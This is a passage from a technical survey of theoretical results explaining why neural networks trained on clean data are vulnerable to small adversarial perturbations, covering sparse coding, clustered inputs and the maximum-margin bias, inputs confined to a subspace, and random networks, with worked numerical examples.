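| Active directions k | Length of the attack, √d/k² | Best possible radius, 1/√k | Radius divided by attack |
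|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 28 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The gap therefore exists for k between about 22 and 100. With fewer than about 22 active directions, the mixtures still form, but exploiting them takes a perturbation large enough to fool any classifier. The ℓ2 theorem does not apply there, and clean training may well be close to optimal. The proof for adversarial training holds only up to about k = d^0.4, so Allen-Zhu and Li can prove that adversarial training beats clean training only for k between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999, or about 22 to 40 active directions in the example.

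The gap is also modest over much of this range. The last column of the table is k^1.5/√d, which equals d^0.04 when k = d^0.36. At that sparsity, a tenfold gap would need 10²⁵ dimensions. The gap becomes large in spaces of realistic size only near k = √d, where the proof that adversarial training removes it no longer applies. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of why tiny perturbations fool image classifiers than of how large the effect is.

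The result for ℓ∞ perturbations assumes that the dictionary directions are not too spread out over the input coordinates. Perturbations of size about 1/k² then fool the classifier trained on clean data, while the adversarially trained one withstands perturbations up to about 1/k^1.75. With k = 28 these sizes are 0.0013 and 0.003. The first is smaller for every k, so the main text states the result for k as small as a very small power of d. But the appendix proves the clean-training half only for k above about d^(1/3), because its bound on how much the attack's effect varies between inputs is too loose when fewer directions are active.

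### Models that cannot be robust at all

Under the same data model, the neural tangent kernel is a second case, besides linear classifiers, in which the family of functions causes the fragility rather than training. The kernel describes a very wide network whose hidden weights barely move from their random starting values. Training only adjusts how the network combines fixed random features, so no neuron can align with a dictionary direction.

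Allen-Zhu and Li prove that such a model cannot be robust on sparse inputs, whatever algorithm trains it. They consider the easiest version of the data, in which the dictionary directions are the input coordinates and there is no noise, so a linear classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs. For every setting of the kernel model's trainable weights, ℓ∞ perturbations of size 1/k^100 still raise the error to about 50% or more, no better than guessing. The same is true of all polynomials of constant degree. An adversarially trained ReLU network can withstand much larger perturbations, of about 1/k^1.76.

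Intuitively, these simpler models cannot set small signals to zero, so thousands of tiny changes can still add up, as they do in the linear classifier. However, the result is purely asymptotic. It applies when k is a very small power of d, and the proof as written requires d > k^10,000,000.

### Gradient descent or the training objective?

Allen-Zhu and Li describe the accumulation of dense mixtures as a special property of gradient descent. When the noise is large, Mw⋆ alone is useless as a classifier, but it remains correlated with the label at every step. Because gradient descent is a local method, it responds to this correlation whether or not the direction is useful in the final network.

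They also report that if training starts from the pure features, with wᵢ = Mᵢ, clean training still adds the mixtures. Gradient descent leaves this robust solution because adding some of the mixture lowers the clean training objective. With small steps, it moves only where the objective gets lower, and if the pure network were an exact minimiser, the gradient there would be zero and the weights would not move. The drift is therefore not further evidence against gradient descent itself.

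The gradient formula leads to the same conclusion for other optimisers. Wherever the full gradient is zero, the shrinkage from the penalty must cancel the push from the loss. For noiseless inputs this means that every neuron satisfies

λ(1 + ‖wᵢ‖) · ⟨wᵢ, Mw⋆⟩ = E[ ℓ′ · 1(neuron i fires) · |⟨w⋆, z⟩| ]

For a pure feature of length about 1, the left side is of order 1/d. The right side is of order k/d unless the loss is very small, which the penalty prevents by limiting the growth of the weights. The two sides therefore differ by a factor of about k, so a network of pure features is not a stationary point of this objective, and an optimiser run to convergence would not end there.

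The mixture improves the objective by raising the score on clean inputs relative to the length of the weights. Suppose each neuron is w⋆ⱼMⱼ + t · Mw⋆, with one neuron per direction and the same neurons firing as before. The score on a clean input is then proportional to 1 + kt, and each neuron's squared length is about 1 + dt². The ratio of score to length is largest at t = k/d, the amount of mixture that clean training produces. In the example, this makes the score about 4% higher for the same total weight. The fragile weights in the linear example with 101 coordinates also gave a larger score for a given length.

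As in that example, an ℓ1 penalty would change the outcome. If the dictionary directions are the input coordinates, the penalty would be 28 for the mixture and 1 for the main component, and the mixture's benefit would no longer outweigh its penalty.

So in this setting the bias comes mostly from the regularised logistic loss. The claim that a robust network is also a global minimiser holds only approximately. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the objective, averaged over the steps of clean training, tends to zero as d grows. Their proof compares the trained network with a set of pure features, for which the penalty and a linearised version of the loss also tend to zero. The two solutions therefore have nearly equal objective values in the limit, and the mixture's advantage, which is of order k²/d, vanishes. An optimiser that stopped as soon as the objective was small could return either network.

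Without any penalty, gradient descent itself would have to produce the preference for a large score relative to the weights, as it does for linear classifiers on separable data. The authors say their result extends to other values of λ, but their proof does not cover λ = 0, because the training time it allows for the mixture to build up is proportional to 1/λ.

The claim about data holds either way, because the mixture appears in the gradient of the population loss. But if the objective causes the non-robustness, changing the optimiser will do little, while changing the penalty might help.

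### The parts set by hand

Raising the threshold by hand makes the problem easier for the network, because it supplies roughly the threshold that a robust solution needs. Allen-Zhu and Li justify this step on the grounds that neurons also fire on fewer and fewer inputs during ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They add that the threshold would grow by itself under gradient descent if the noise spikes were large enough, but they omit the proof. A learned threshold seems unlikely to prevent the fragility, because the attack works through neurons that are already firing, and a threshold high enough to stop it would also block the real signals.

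The fixed output weights are a similar simplification. If neuron i had an output weight aᵢ, the gradient for its hidden weights would contain a factor of aᵢ, and so would its contribution to the score. The product aᵢ² is never negative, so the mixtures would still add up in the same direction. However, the theorem does not cover training both layers together, and this argument doesn't determine how large the mixtures would become in that case.

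Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, provide some evidence that the output layer is not the source of the problem. They prove for a similar sparse coding model that if each hidden neuron contains only one dictionary direction, training a new output layer on clean data keeps the network robust. They also replaced the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a new one trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 0.1% when the original network had also been trained on clean images.

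### Many minimisers of the clean loss

Xing and colleagues also study the choice between solutions without analysing a particular optimiser. They drop the weight penalty and examine which networks come close to minimising the population loss. Their networks use a threshold similar to the one above, and each neuron may contain up to m directions with weights of similar size.

Mixing several directions in one neuron causes fragility in a different way here. Suppose a neuron contains directions 1 and 2, and only direction 1 is active in the input. Direction 1 makes the neuron fire, and the attacker can then change its output through direction 2 as well. If every neuron is pure, containing only one direction, the attacker can use only the k active directions, and the score changes by at most about √k per unit of perturbation. If mixing makes every neuron fire, this rises to √d, where d is the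 number of dimensions. With 28 active directions and 10,000 dimensions, √k is about 5 and √d is 100.

They find that many networks have a clean loss vanishingly close to its minimum, but an attack of length ε raises their adversarial loss above its minimum by order ε√(mk). When the adversarial loss is also close to its minimum, almost all the neurons are pure. The clean loss of these robust networks can exceed its minimum by order ε√k, so the result does not show that a network can be robust without any increase in clean loss.

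In the classification model, the labels are random, with probabilities that depend on z, so unlimited data determine the score as well as its sign. Many networks with different hidden weights still come close to producing that score on clean inputs, but only some of them are robust.

This result does not show which classifier gradient descent would reach. It also does not cover Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures, because it requires m to be much smaller than d/k, which is 357 in the example, and a dense mixture contains nearly all 10,000 directions.

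### What sparsity contributes

The formulas show why Allen-Zhu and Li count the structure of the inputs, along with gradient descent, as a cause of non-robustness. If nearly all the directions were active in every input, k would be close to d, and the best possible radius of 1/√k would be about the same as the linear classifier's 1/√d. Sparsity makes a more robust classifier possible, and it also ensures that the mixtures have almost no effect on the network's output for clean inputs. But if the inputs are too sparse, each neuron fires so rarely that its mixture is too weak to matter.

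Real images have more structure than the model, in which the entries of z are independent. The edges in a photograph, for example, form outlines and textures. The authors expect that the fragile part of a neuron trained on natural images may have properties besides density, and they call their work a provisional first step.

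## Clustered inputs: averaged features and maximum-margin solutions

Allen-Zhu and Li's proof relies on a weight penalty and on a threshold that they raise by hand. For data that fall into clusters, several groups have proved similar results without either. Their networks train on the plain logistic loss and can learn the thresholds, but still end up non-robust.

### The cluster model

The data consist of k clusters (k no longer counts active directions, as it did for sparse inputs). Cluster j has a centre μⱼ, which is a vector of length √d, and a fixed label yⱼ, which is +1 or −1. An input from this cluster is

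x = μⱼ + ξ

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The noise has length about σ√d, so with σ = 1 it is as long as the centre. A class such as "animal" might contain one cluster for dogs and another for birds, but the training labels give only the class.

The centres are exactly or nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors of length √d lie √(2d) apart, so no classifier can have a robust radius much larger than half that distance, √(d/2).

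The running example has d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class and exactly perpendicular centres. Each centre has length 100, centres from opposite classes are about 141 apart, and the best possible radius is about 71.

The training set contains enough information to build a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is small, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is accurate and withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d.

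### Four networks that fit the same clusters

A network with only two hidden neurons can classify all 100 centres correctly:

f(x) = ReLU(⟨u₊, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨u₋, x⟩)

Here u₊ is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and u₋ is the same for the negative centres. Each neuron's weight vector is therefore proportional to the average of its class's centres. At a positive centre μ₁, the product ⟨μ₁, μ₁⟩/d is 1 and all the other products are 0, so the score is 1. The score at every negative centre is −1.

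Suppose an attacker subtracts s times every positive centre from μ₁ and adds s times every negative centre. Then

⟨u₊, μ₁ + δ⟩ = 1 − 50s

⟨u₋, μ₁ + δ⟩ = 50s

f(μ₁ + δ) = 1 − 100s

The score reaches zero at s = 0.01. The perturbation is a sum of 100 perpendicular vectors, each of length 100s, so its length at that point is √100 · 100 · 0.01 = 10. For general k and d, the same calculation gives s = 1/k and a length of √(d/k).

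A perturbation of length 10 changes a typical coordinate by 0.1, while a centre's coordinates are typically about 1 in size. Random noise with σ = 1 is ten times as long as this perturbation but typically changes the score by only about 0.1.

A linear classifier with weights u₊ − u₋ also has a radius of 10, and no linear classifier has a larger radius on these centres. The averaged network's hidden layer therefore adds no robustness.

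A more robust network gives each cluster its own neuron with a threshold t:

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · ReLU((⟨μⱼ, x⟩/d − t)/(1 − t))

At each centre, that cluster's neuron outputs 1 and the other 99 output 0. Vardi and colleagues' construction for perpendicular points uses a threshold of t = 0.5. An attacker then has to lower ⟨μ₁, x⟩/d from 1 to 0.5 or raise the corresponding product for an opposing centre from 0 to 0.5, and either change takes a perturbation of length 50. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 gives the best possible radius, 71.

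With t = 0, the network still has a separate neuron for each cluster, but it is fragile because all 50 opposing neurons are now exactly at the threshold where they begin to fire. An attacker can lower the product for μ₁ by s and raise the product for every opposing centre by s, which changes the score to 1 − 51s. The score reaches zero when the perturbation has length 100/√51, or about 14.

If each neuron instead sums g centres of its class, the required length is 100/√(g + 50), which falls from 14 for separate neurons to 10 for full averages. Most of the lost robustness therefore comes from the missing thresholds, and averaging accounts only for the final drop from 14 to 10.

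### The margin theorem for networks

Which of these networks does training favour? For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent approaches the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. A similar theorem holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network with hidden-layer biases is homogeneous with L = 2, so doubling all its weights and biases quadruples its scores.

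Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin, which is the lowest score in favour of the correct label over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ lists all the network's weights and biases. They assume that at some moment the total logistic loss over the training set is below ln 2 (about 0.69). Every training example is then classified correctly, because a single misclassified example would contribute at least ln 2. From then on, gradient flow never decreases a smoothed version of the normalised margin. The loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit.

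Their proof left open whether the direction of the weights settles down. They even give a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for a broad class of homogeneous networks, including those with ReLU and convolutional layers. Together, the two papers show that the direction converges to a KKT point of this problem:

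minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

This is the maximum-margin problem in parameter space. KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At a KKT point, all the constraints hold and there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), with λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ · f(xᵢ) is exactly 1

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Roughly, these conditions mean that no small change to the weights can shorten θ without pushing some score below 1. The best solution satisfies them, but worse ones can too.

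For ReLU networks, the theorem covers gradient flow only. Lyu and Li's version for gradient descent with finite steps needs a smoother activation function.

### A large margin can mean a small radius

For a linear classifier, short weights put the boundary far from the data. Vardi and colleagues show that this does not always hold for networks. They compare networks with and without thresholds on d perpendicular training points, half in each class. Removing the thresholds shortens the weights, but a perturbation of length 2√2 is then enough to flip a label in any dimension. With thresholds, flipping a label takes a perturbation of length √d/2.

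The same comparison for the four networks of the running example, with the weights split between the two layers so as to make ½‖θ‖² as small as possible, gives:

| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, threshold 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 neurons, threshold 0.29 | 41 | 71 |
| 100 neurons, no thresholds | 1 | 14 |
| 2 averaged neurons | 0.14 | 10 |

All four networks give every centre a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The averaged network needs the least weight because one neuron covers 50 clusters, and the sum of 50 perpendicular vectors is only about 7 times as long as each of them.

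Without biases, averaging is optimal. A neuron with weight vector w has a total output of at most √50 · 100 · ‖w‖ over the 50 positive centres, and it reaches this maximum only if w points along the centres' sum. Any network that spreads its weight differently therefore needs more weight to bring all 50 scores up to 1.

Thresholds seem to increase the value especially sharply here because the input vectors are long, so the weights can be small but the biases cannot. Even if biases were not counted, the network with threshold 0.29 would have a value of 1.4, ten times that of the averaged network.

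Lyu and Li drew a more hopeful conclusion from their theorem, suggesting that longer training might make networks more robust because the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance from a training example to the boundary. They observed noticeable improvements in their experiments. But the bound can be very loose. In the example, it is 3.5 for the averaged network, whose true radius is 10, and 0.012 for the network with threshold 0.29, whose true radius is 71. Training can therefore raise the bound while the true radius falls.

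These results are better evidence for an implicit bias than the sparse coding theorem, whose training objective included a penalty that favoured the fragile network. Here the loss has no penalty, and any of the four networks can bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the bias toward short weights comes from gradient flow itself. Adding a small ℓ2 penalty would not help because, as Lyu and Li note, the best solution to the penalised loss approaches the maximum-margin network, as it does for linear classifiers.

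### Every KKT point is fragile

Gradient flow may converge to a KKT point that is not the optimum, so a proof of fragility has to cover every KKT point. For example, if the neurons have no biases, the network with 100 separate neurons is also a KKT point, although its value of ½‖θ‖² is seven times the minimum.

The KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training examples:

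wⱼ = aⱼ · Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ gᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here aⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, and gᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron's input on example i is positive, 0 if it is negative, and between 0 and 1 if it is zero.

Vardi and colleagues use this to prove that every KKT point is fragile when the training examples are nearly perpendicular. They assume n examples of length √d, with a fixed minimum share in each class, and they require

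n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. Under these conditions, a single vector z in the direction of Σ yᵢxᵢ, with length of order √(d/n), flips the label of every training example when the attacker subtracts yᵢz.

The proof first shows that every example has a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. An example with a higher score would have λᵢ = 0, so it would contribute nothing to the neurons, and its score would have to come from its small overlaps with other examples. One of those examples would then need a coefficient so large that its own score exceeded 1. But then its λ would also be zero, which contradicts its having a large coefficient.

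Subtracting z from a positive example lowers or leaves unchanged the input to every neuron that counts towards the positive class, and raises the input to every opposing neuron. Some opposing neurons may be off at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. A short first part of the perturbation brings them all to the point of firing, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1. So no KKT network can have the high thresholds that protect the robust network.

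With d = 10,000, the condition allows up to 3,333 perpendicular examples. For examples in random directions, p is typically a few hundred, so the condition allows only about a dozen. A corollary applies the same limit only to the examples whose score is exactly 1, but the perturbation it guarantees flips only those examples. Frei and colleagues note that it is unclear in advance when so few examples would have that score.

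Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that many training examples usually have scores near the lowest. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions (about 31,600 points when d = 1,000), and at least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the lowest score. A small perturbation still flipped all of them, so the fragility extends well beyond the theorem's conditions. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise their training sets, and the experiments cannot show what happens when more data reveal more of a real pattern.

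### From training points to fresh inputs

Frei and colleagues extend the argument to fresh inputs by requiring the cluster centres, rather than the training examples, to be nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be much larger than d. With at least k·ln²d examples, and with a fixed minimum share of the clusters in each class, three things hold with high probability:

- A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster classifies nearly all fresh inputs correctly and withstands every perturbation up to √d/8.
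- Every KKT network also classifies nearly all fresh inputs correctly.
- One vector in the direction of Σ yⱼμⱼ, with length of order √(d/k), fools every KKT network on nearly all fresh inputs.

The attack direction depends only on the centres and their labels, so it works for networks of any width, trained from any starting weights and on any typical sample. It is the direction of the average of y·x over the data, which also gave the attack on sparse inputs.

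The best possible radius is √(k/2) times the averaged network's radius, where k is the number of clusters. This factor is 1 for two clusters and only 2.2 for ten. The theorem shows fragility only when the number of clusters grows with the dimension. The factor can still be large when the cluster centres are perpendicular. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, Vardi and colleagues' condition allows 1,024 perpendicular points, which gives a factor of about 23.

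The noise condition is more restrictive. Frei and colleagues require

k(p + 4σ√d · ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d · ln d + 1)/10

where p is now the largest inner product between two centres. In the running example, this holds only for σ up to about 0.0024. With σ = 1 and 10,000 dimensions, even a single cluster would violate it. The theorem does cover σ = 1 with a number of clusters close to √d, but only in far higher dimensions. These are sufficient conditions with generous constants, so fragility may well appear outside them, but at realistic sizes the proof covers only very tight clusters.

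### Watching the neurons average

KKT theorems describe the end of training but not how the network gets there. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured more specifically that gradient flow from small starting weights brings a wide ReLU network close to the averaged network on tightly clustered data. For centres of length 1, they find critical radii of 1/√k for the averaged network and √2/2 for a robust alternative with a changed activation function. With k = 100 and centres scaled to length 100, these radii become the 10 and 71 of the running example.

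Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with finite steps. They assume that the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, the noise has σ = 1, and the hidden layer has on the order of k neurons with trainable weights and biases. They fix the output weights, which are trainable in Min and Vidal's conjecture. The starting weights need a tiny variance, at most of order η/k⁵, where the step size η is at most of order 1/d².

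After a number of steps of order 1/η, every hidden neuron's weight vector is close to

λ · Σⱼ μⱼ/d, summed over the clusters of the neuron's own class

with the same factor λ for all neurons. The remaining error is small even compared with a single cluster's contribution, so all the clusters have nearly equal weight. The biases are too small to act as thresholds. Clean accuracy is close to 100%, while robust accuracy is close to zero for perturbations of order √(d/k). The result remains valid for up to roughly exp(√k) steps.

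Averaging begins while the weights are still tiny. All the scores are near zero at that point, so every training example has the same influence on the gradient. Gradient descent moves a positive neuron towards every positive example it fires on and away from every negative one. With σ = 1, the noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, so a neuron with random weights fires on some inputs from nearly every cluster. This is probably why each neuron's weights end up containing all the centres of its class.

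Without noise, a neuron may learn only some of the centres. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) study gradient flow for regression with a squared loss on orthogonal training points in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. In the limit as the starting weights approach zero, each neuron first turns towards a weighted sum of the unfitted points that have the matching sign and already activate it. One neuron then suddenly grows and fits its whole group, and the process repeats with the remaining points.

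In the running example, a randomly initialised neuron would fire on about half of the 50 centres in its class. The formula above gives a radius of 11.5 for a network whose neurons each sum 25 centres, so partial averaging would be almost as harmful as full averaging.

Unlike the KKT approach, the theorem of Li and colleagues does not require infinite training time or assume that the network fits the training data. But it requires small initial weights and a very high dimension. With all constants set to 1, its condition d ≥ k¹⁰ allows at most two clusters in 10,000 dimensions, and 100 clusters would need 10²⁰ dimensions.

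### How much data the theorems allow

Without noise, the cluster model's distribution consists of only k different inputs, so the population loss is the average loss over those k points. Frei and colleagues note that their theorem reduces to that of Vardi and colleagues in this case. Vardi and colleagues state their theorem for a finite training set, but it also applies to gradient flow on the exact population loss of such a distribution, and so to unlimited data. In the running example, gradient flow converges to a fragile network once the average loss falls below 0.0069.

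With noise, Frei and colleagues' theorem, like Li and colleagues', covers only the weaker sense of "unlimited". For d = 10,000, k = 100 clusters and a 1% chance of failure, Frei and colleagues' formulas allow between about 8,500 and 54 million examples. Li and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of k⁷ examples or more, which is 10¹⁴ for the same k if the constant is 1.

Beyond the upper limits, the overlap between Gaussian clusters acts as label noise, and the proofs no longer work. With infinitely many examples, no continuous score can fit them all, so the margin theorem does not apply.

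In the running example with σ = 1, the averaged network misclassifies a fresh input with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. For a classifier that picks the nearest centre, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This robust classifier would therefore be more accurate on an infinite sample. But one would need about 10²³ examples to expect even a single clean input that the averaged network gets wrong, so the two classifiers are equally accurate on any dataset that could exist. None of the theorems determines whether gradient flow on the exact population loss would eventually classify such rare inputs correctly.

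### How long the limit takes

The margin theorem describes a limit that ordinary training runs do not reach. Lyu and Li show that the weights of a two-layer network grow only like √(ln t) with training time t. When they trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. Increasing the learning rate as the loss fell raised the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, with the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Vardi and colleagues also used a growing learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

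Smorodinsky and colleagues explain the slow convergence in their network of two neurons and two points. The points lie at −1 and +1, and the network's boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The boundary approaches zero very slowly because the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. With the usual starting values, the biases are zero and the boundary starts at zero. Training first moves it away, then slowly brings it back.

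The loss of robustness is modest, however. With starting weights of 2.85 and −0.25 and a step size of 0.05, the radius starts at 1, drops to about 0.79 after roughly 600 steps, and recovers to about 0.90 after a million steps and 0.95 after a trillion. A loss this small cannot explain why tiny perturbations make a network misclassify inputs.

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues guarantees a fragile limit on clustered data, but a network that starts out robust can stay robust for a long time because convergence is slow. Suppose training on the 100 noiseless centres starts from the network with one neuron per cluster and a threshold of 0.5, scaled so that every score is 5. Each neuron fires only on its own centre. Gradient descent increases its weights much faster than it changes its bias, so the threshold gradually shrinks relative to the signal. As a result, the radius first grows from 50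 to about 70 after a million steps of size 0.1. After a trillion steps it is still about 63, and it would take more than 10²⁰⁰ steps to fall to 20.

The starting weights therefore matter a great deal in practice, even though the KKT theorems hold whatever they are. A real network becomes fragile on such data because it starts from small random weights and averages the centres early in training, as in the proof by Li and colleagues. Clean training then does almost nothing to separate the centres again, because the averaged network already fits the data.

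## Inputs confined to a subspace: directions that training never corrects

Clean training can also leave a classifier fragile because it never changes some components of the weights. For a single example x, the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden neuron's weight vector is a number times x, so gradient descent only adds weighted sums of inputs to the weights. If all the inputs lie in a subspace (a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane), these sums lie in it too, and the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

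This is true for any number of samples and for the exact population loss, which is the limit of unlimited data. It also applies to the first layer of a deeper fully connected network. Adam is a partial exception, because it rescales each coordinate separately and can push the weights out of a subspace that is not aligned with the coordinate axes.

### A linear example with 10,000 unused coordinates

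Suppose the first coordinate of every input equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other 10,000 coordinates are always zero. A linear classifier starts with random weights of standard deviation 0.1. After about three steps of gradient descent with a step size of 1, the first weight is close to 1 and clean accuracy is 100%. The other 10,000 weights still have their starting values, and their norm is about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

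An attacker who moves an input along the first axis has to move it by 1 to flip its label. Moving it against the unused weights lowers the score by 10 per unit of distance, so a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough. This perturbation changes each unused coordinate by about 0.001. Random noise of the same length would typically change the score by 0.01.

Setting the unused weights to zero would raise the radius to 1 without changing the score of any clean input. The robust and fragile classifiers therefore have exactly the same population loss, whereas in the sparse coding model the training objective slightly favoured the fragile network. The unused coordinates carry no information about the label, so they are not fragile features either.

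But the first weight keeps growing during training, roughly like ln t, while the unused weights stay the same:

| Steps | Learned weight | Logistic loss | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 0.94 | 0.033 |

In the limit both radii reach 1, as the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers implies. The ℓ2 fragility therefore mostly affects short training runs. The ℓ∞ fragility lasts far longer because the absolute values of the unused weights add up to about 800, so reaching an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would take more than 10³⁴⁰ steps.

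### The theorem for ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons and no biases. The inputs lie in a (d − ℓ)-dimensional subspace of ℝ^d, and the theorem assumes nothing else about them, their number or their labels. The hidden layer's initial weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, so each neuron's weight vector starts with length about 1. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, and the output weights are fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m.

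It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · ln(m²d). Then, for any input x in the subspace, with high probability over the starting weights, some perturbation perpendicular to the subspace flips the predicted label and has length at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

where k is the number of neurons that fire on x and count towards the opposite class. Such a perturbation does not bring the input any closer to examples of the other class. It moves the input away from every possible input.

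Melamed and colleagues construct this direction by adding up the unused parts of the opposing neurons' weights and subtracting those of the supporting neurons. When an input moves in this direction, each neuron's own unused part changes what the neuron receives by that part's squared length, about ℓ/d. The change is positive for opposing neurons and negative for supporting ones. The other neurons' unused parts are random relative to the neuron's own and contribute only about √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the neuron's own part dominates, so every opposing neuron receives more and every supporting neuron receives less. The direction is the same for all inputs, except that its sign depends on the predicted label.

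If a constant share of the neurons oppose the label and fire, and a constant share of the dimensions are unused, the required perturbation's length is proportional to the score. Inputs with coordinates of ordinary size have length √d. The inputs nearest the boundary have scores of at most about ln² d, because training practically stops once their scores reach that level. The perturbation is therefore tiny compared with the input when d is large enough.

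For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with d = 3,072, the theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. At this size, ln² d = 64 exceeds √d = 55, and the condition on ℓ allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. A rough estimate suggests that the effect persists at this size. If half of each class's neurons fire, a perturbation of length τ in this direction changes the score by about τ/2. Flipping a score of 5 would then take a perturbation of length about 10, less than a fifth of the input's length.

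As in the linear example, this fragility fades if training continues forever. At a KKT point, every hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so it lies in the subspace, and perpendicular perturbations have no effect. By contrast, the networks that Vardi and colleagues found on nearly perpendicular data are fragile in directions that the training examples span.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

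The unused weights come from initialisation, so the simplest remedy is to start with smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues show that if the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient of the score perpendicular to the subspace is at most β√(2kℓ/m), where k now counts all the neurons that fire. Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this bound below 1/√d. Judging by the gradient at that input, flipping a score of ordinary size then takes a perturbation about as long as the input itself. For d = 3,072, this requires starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual.

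An ℓ2 penalty of strength λ has the same effect more gradually. It multiplies the unused weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step of size η, and the data never push them back up. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps.

One experiment used three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 directions, varied the scale of the first layer's starting weights, and attacked 200 points. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the 32 directions, but had almost no effect on attacks within those directions. Small starting weights also do not prevent feature averaging on clustered inputs, since the proof by Li and colleagues that it occurs assumes them.

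The starting scale can also affect which directions a network relies on within the data's subspace. Vardi describes a result for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights. If trained indefinitely, these networks favour classifiers that use few coordinates. If training stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the starting weights are large relative to that target, they favour classifiers with a small ℓ2 norm instead. In the earlier example with 101 coordinates, the first bias would give an ℓ∞ radius of 1 and the second a radius of 0.18.

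### Networks with random weights

The unused part of a trained network is still a random network, and random networks can be fragile. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed input x and most choices of weights, a perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. This holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones for which a robust classifier exists.

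Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than input dimensions. For an input of length √d, the output of such a network and the length of its gradient are both about 1. The gradient barely changes within distances much smaller than √d, so the network is almost linear there, and a single step of length about 1 along the gradient can flip the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU networks, a step along the sum of the hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, would also work. This is the same kind of universal direction as in the subspace theorem, but in networks far wider than that theorem allows.

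Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for any constant depth and a wide range of widths. If the depth instead grows like a power of the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function and has no such perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d again suffices for convolutional networks with smooth activations.

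These theorems apply before training, when a network's accuracy is no better than guessing. Bartlett and colleagues note that rescaling the weights of a random ReLU network leaves the required perturbation unchanged, because the output and its gradient scale together. Training on data confined to a subspace, however, raises the output through the directions the data use and leaves the gradient in the unused directions at its initial size. Smaller initial weights therefore help a trained network but not an untrained one.

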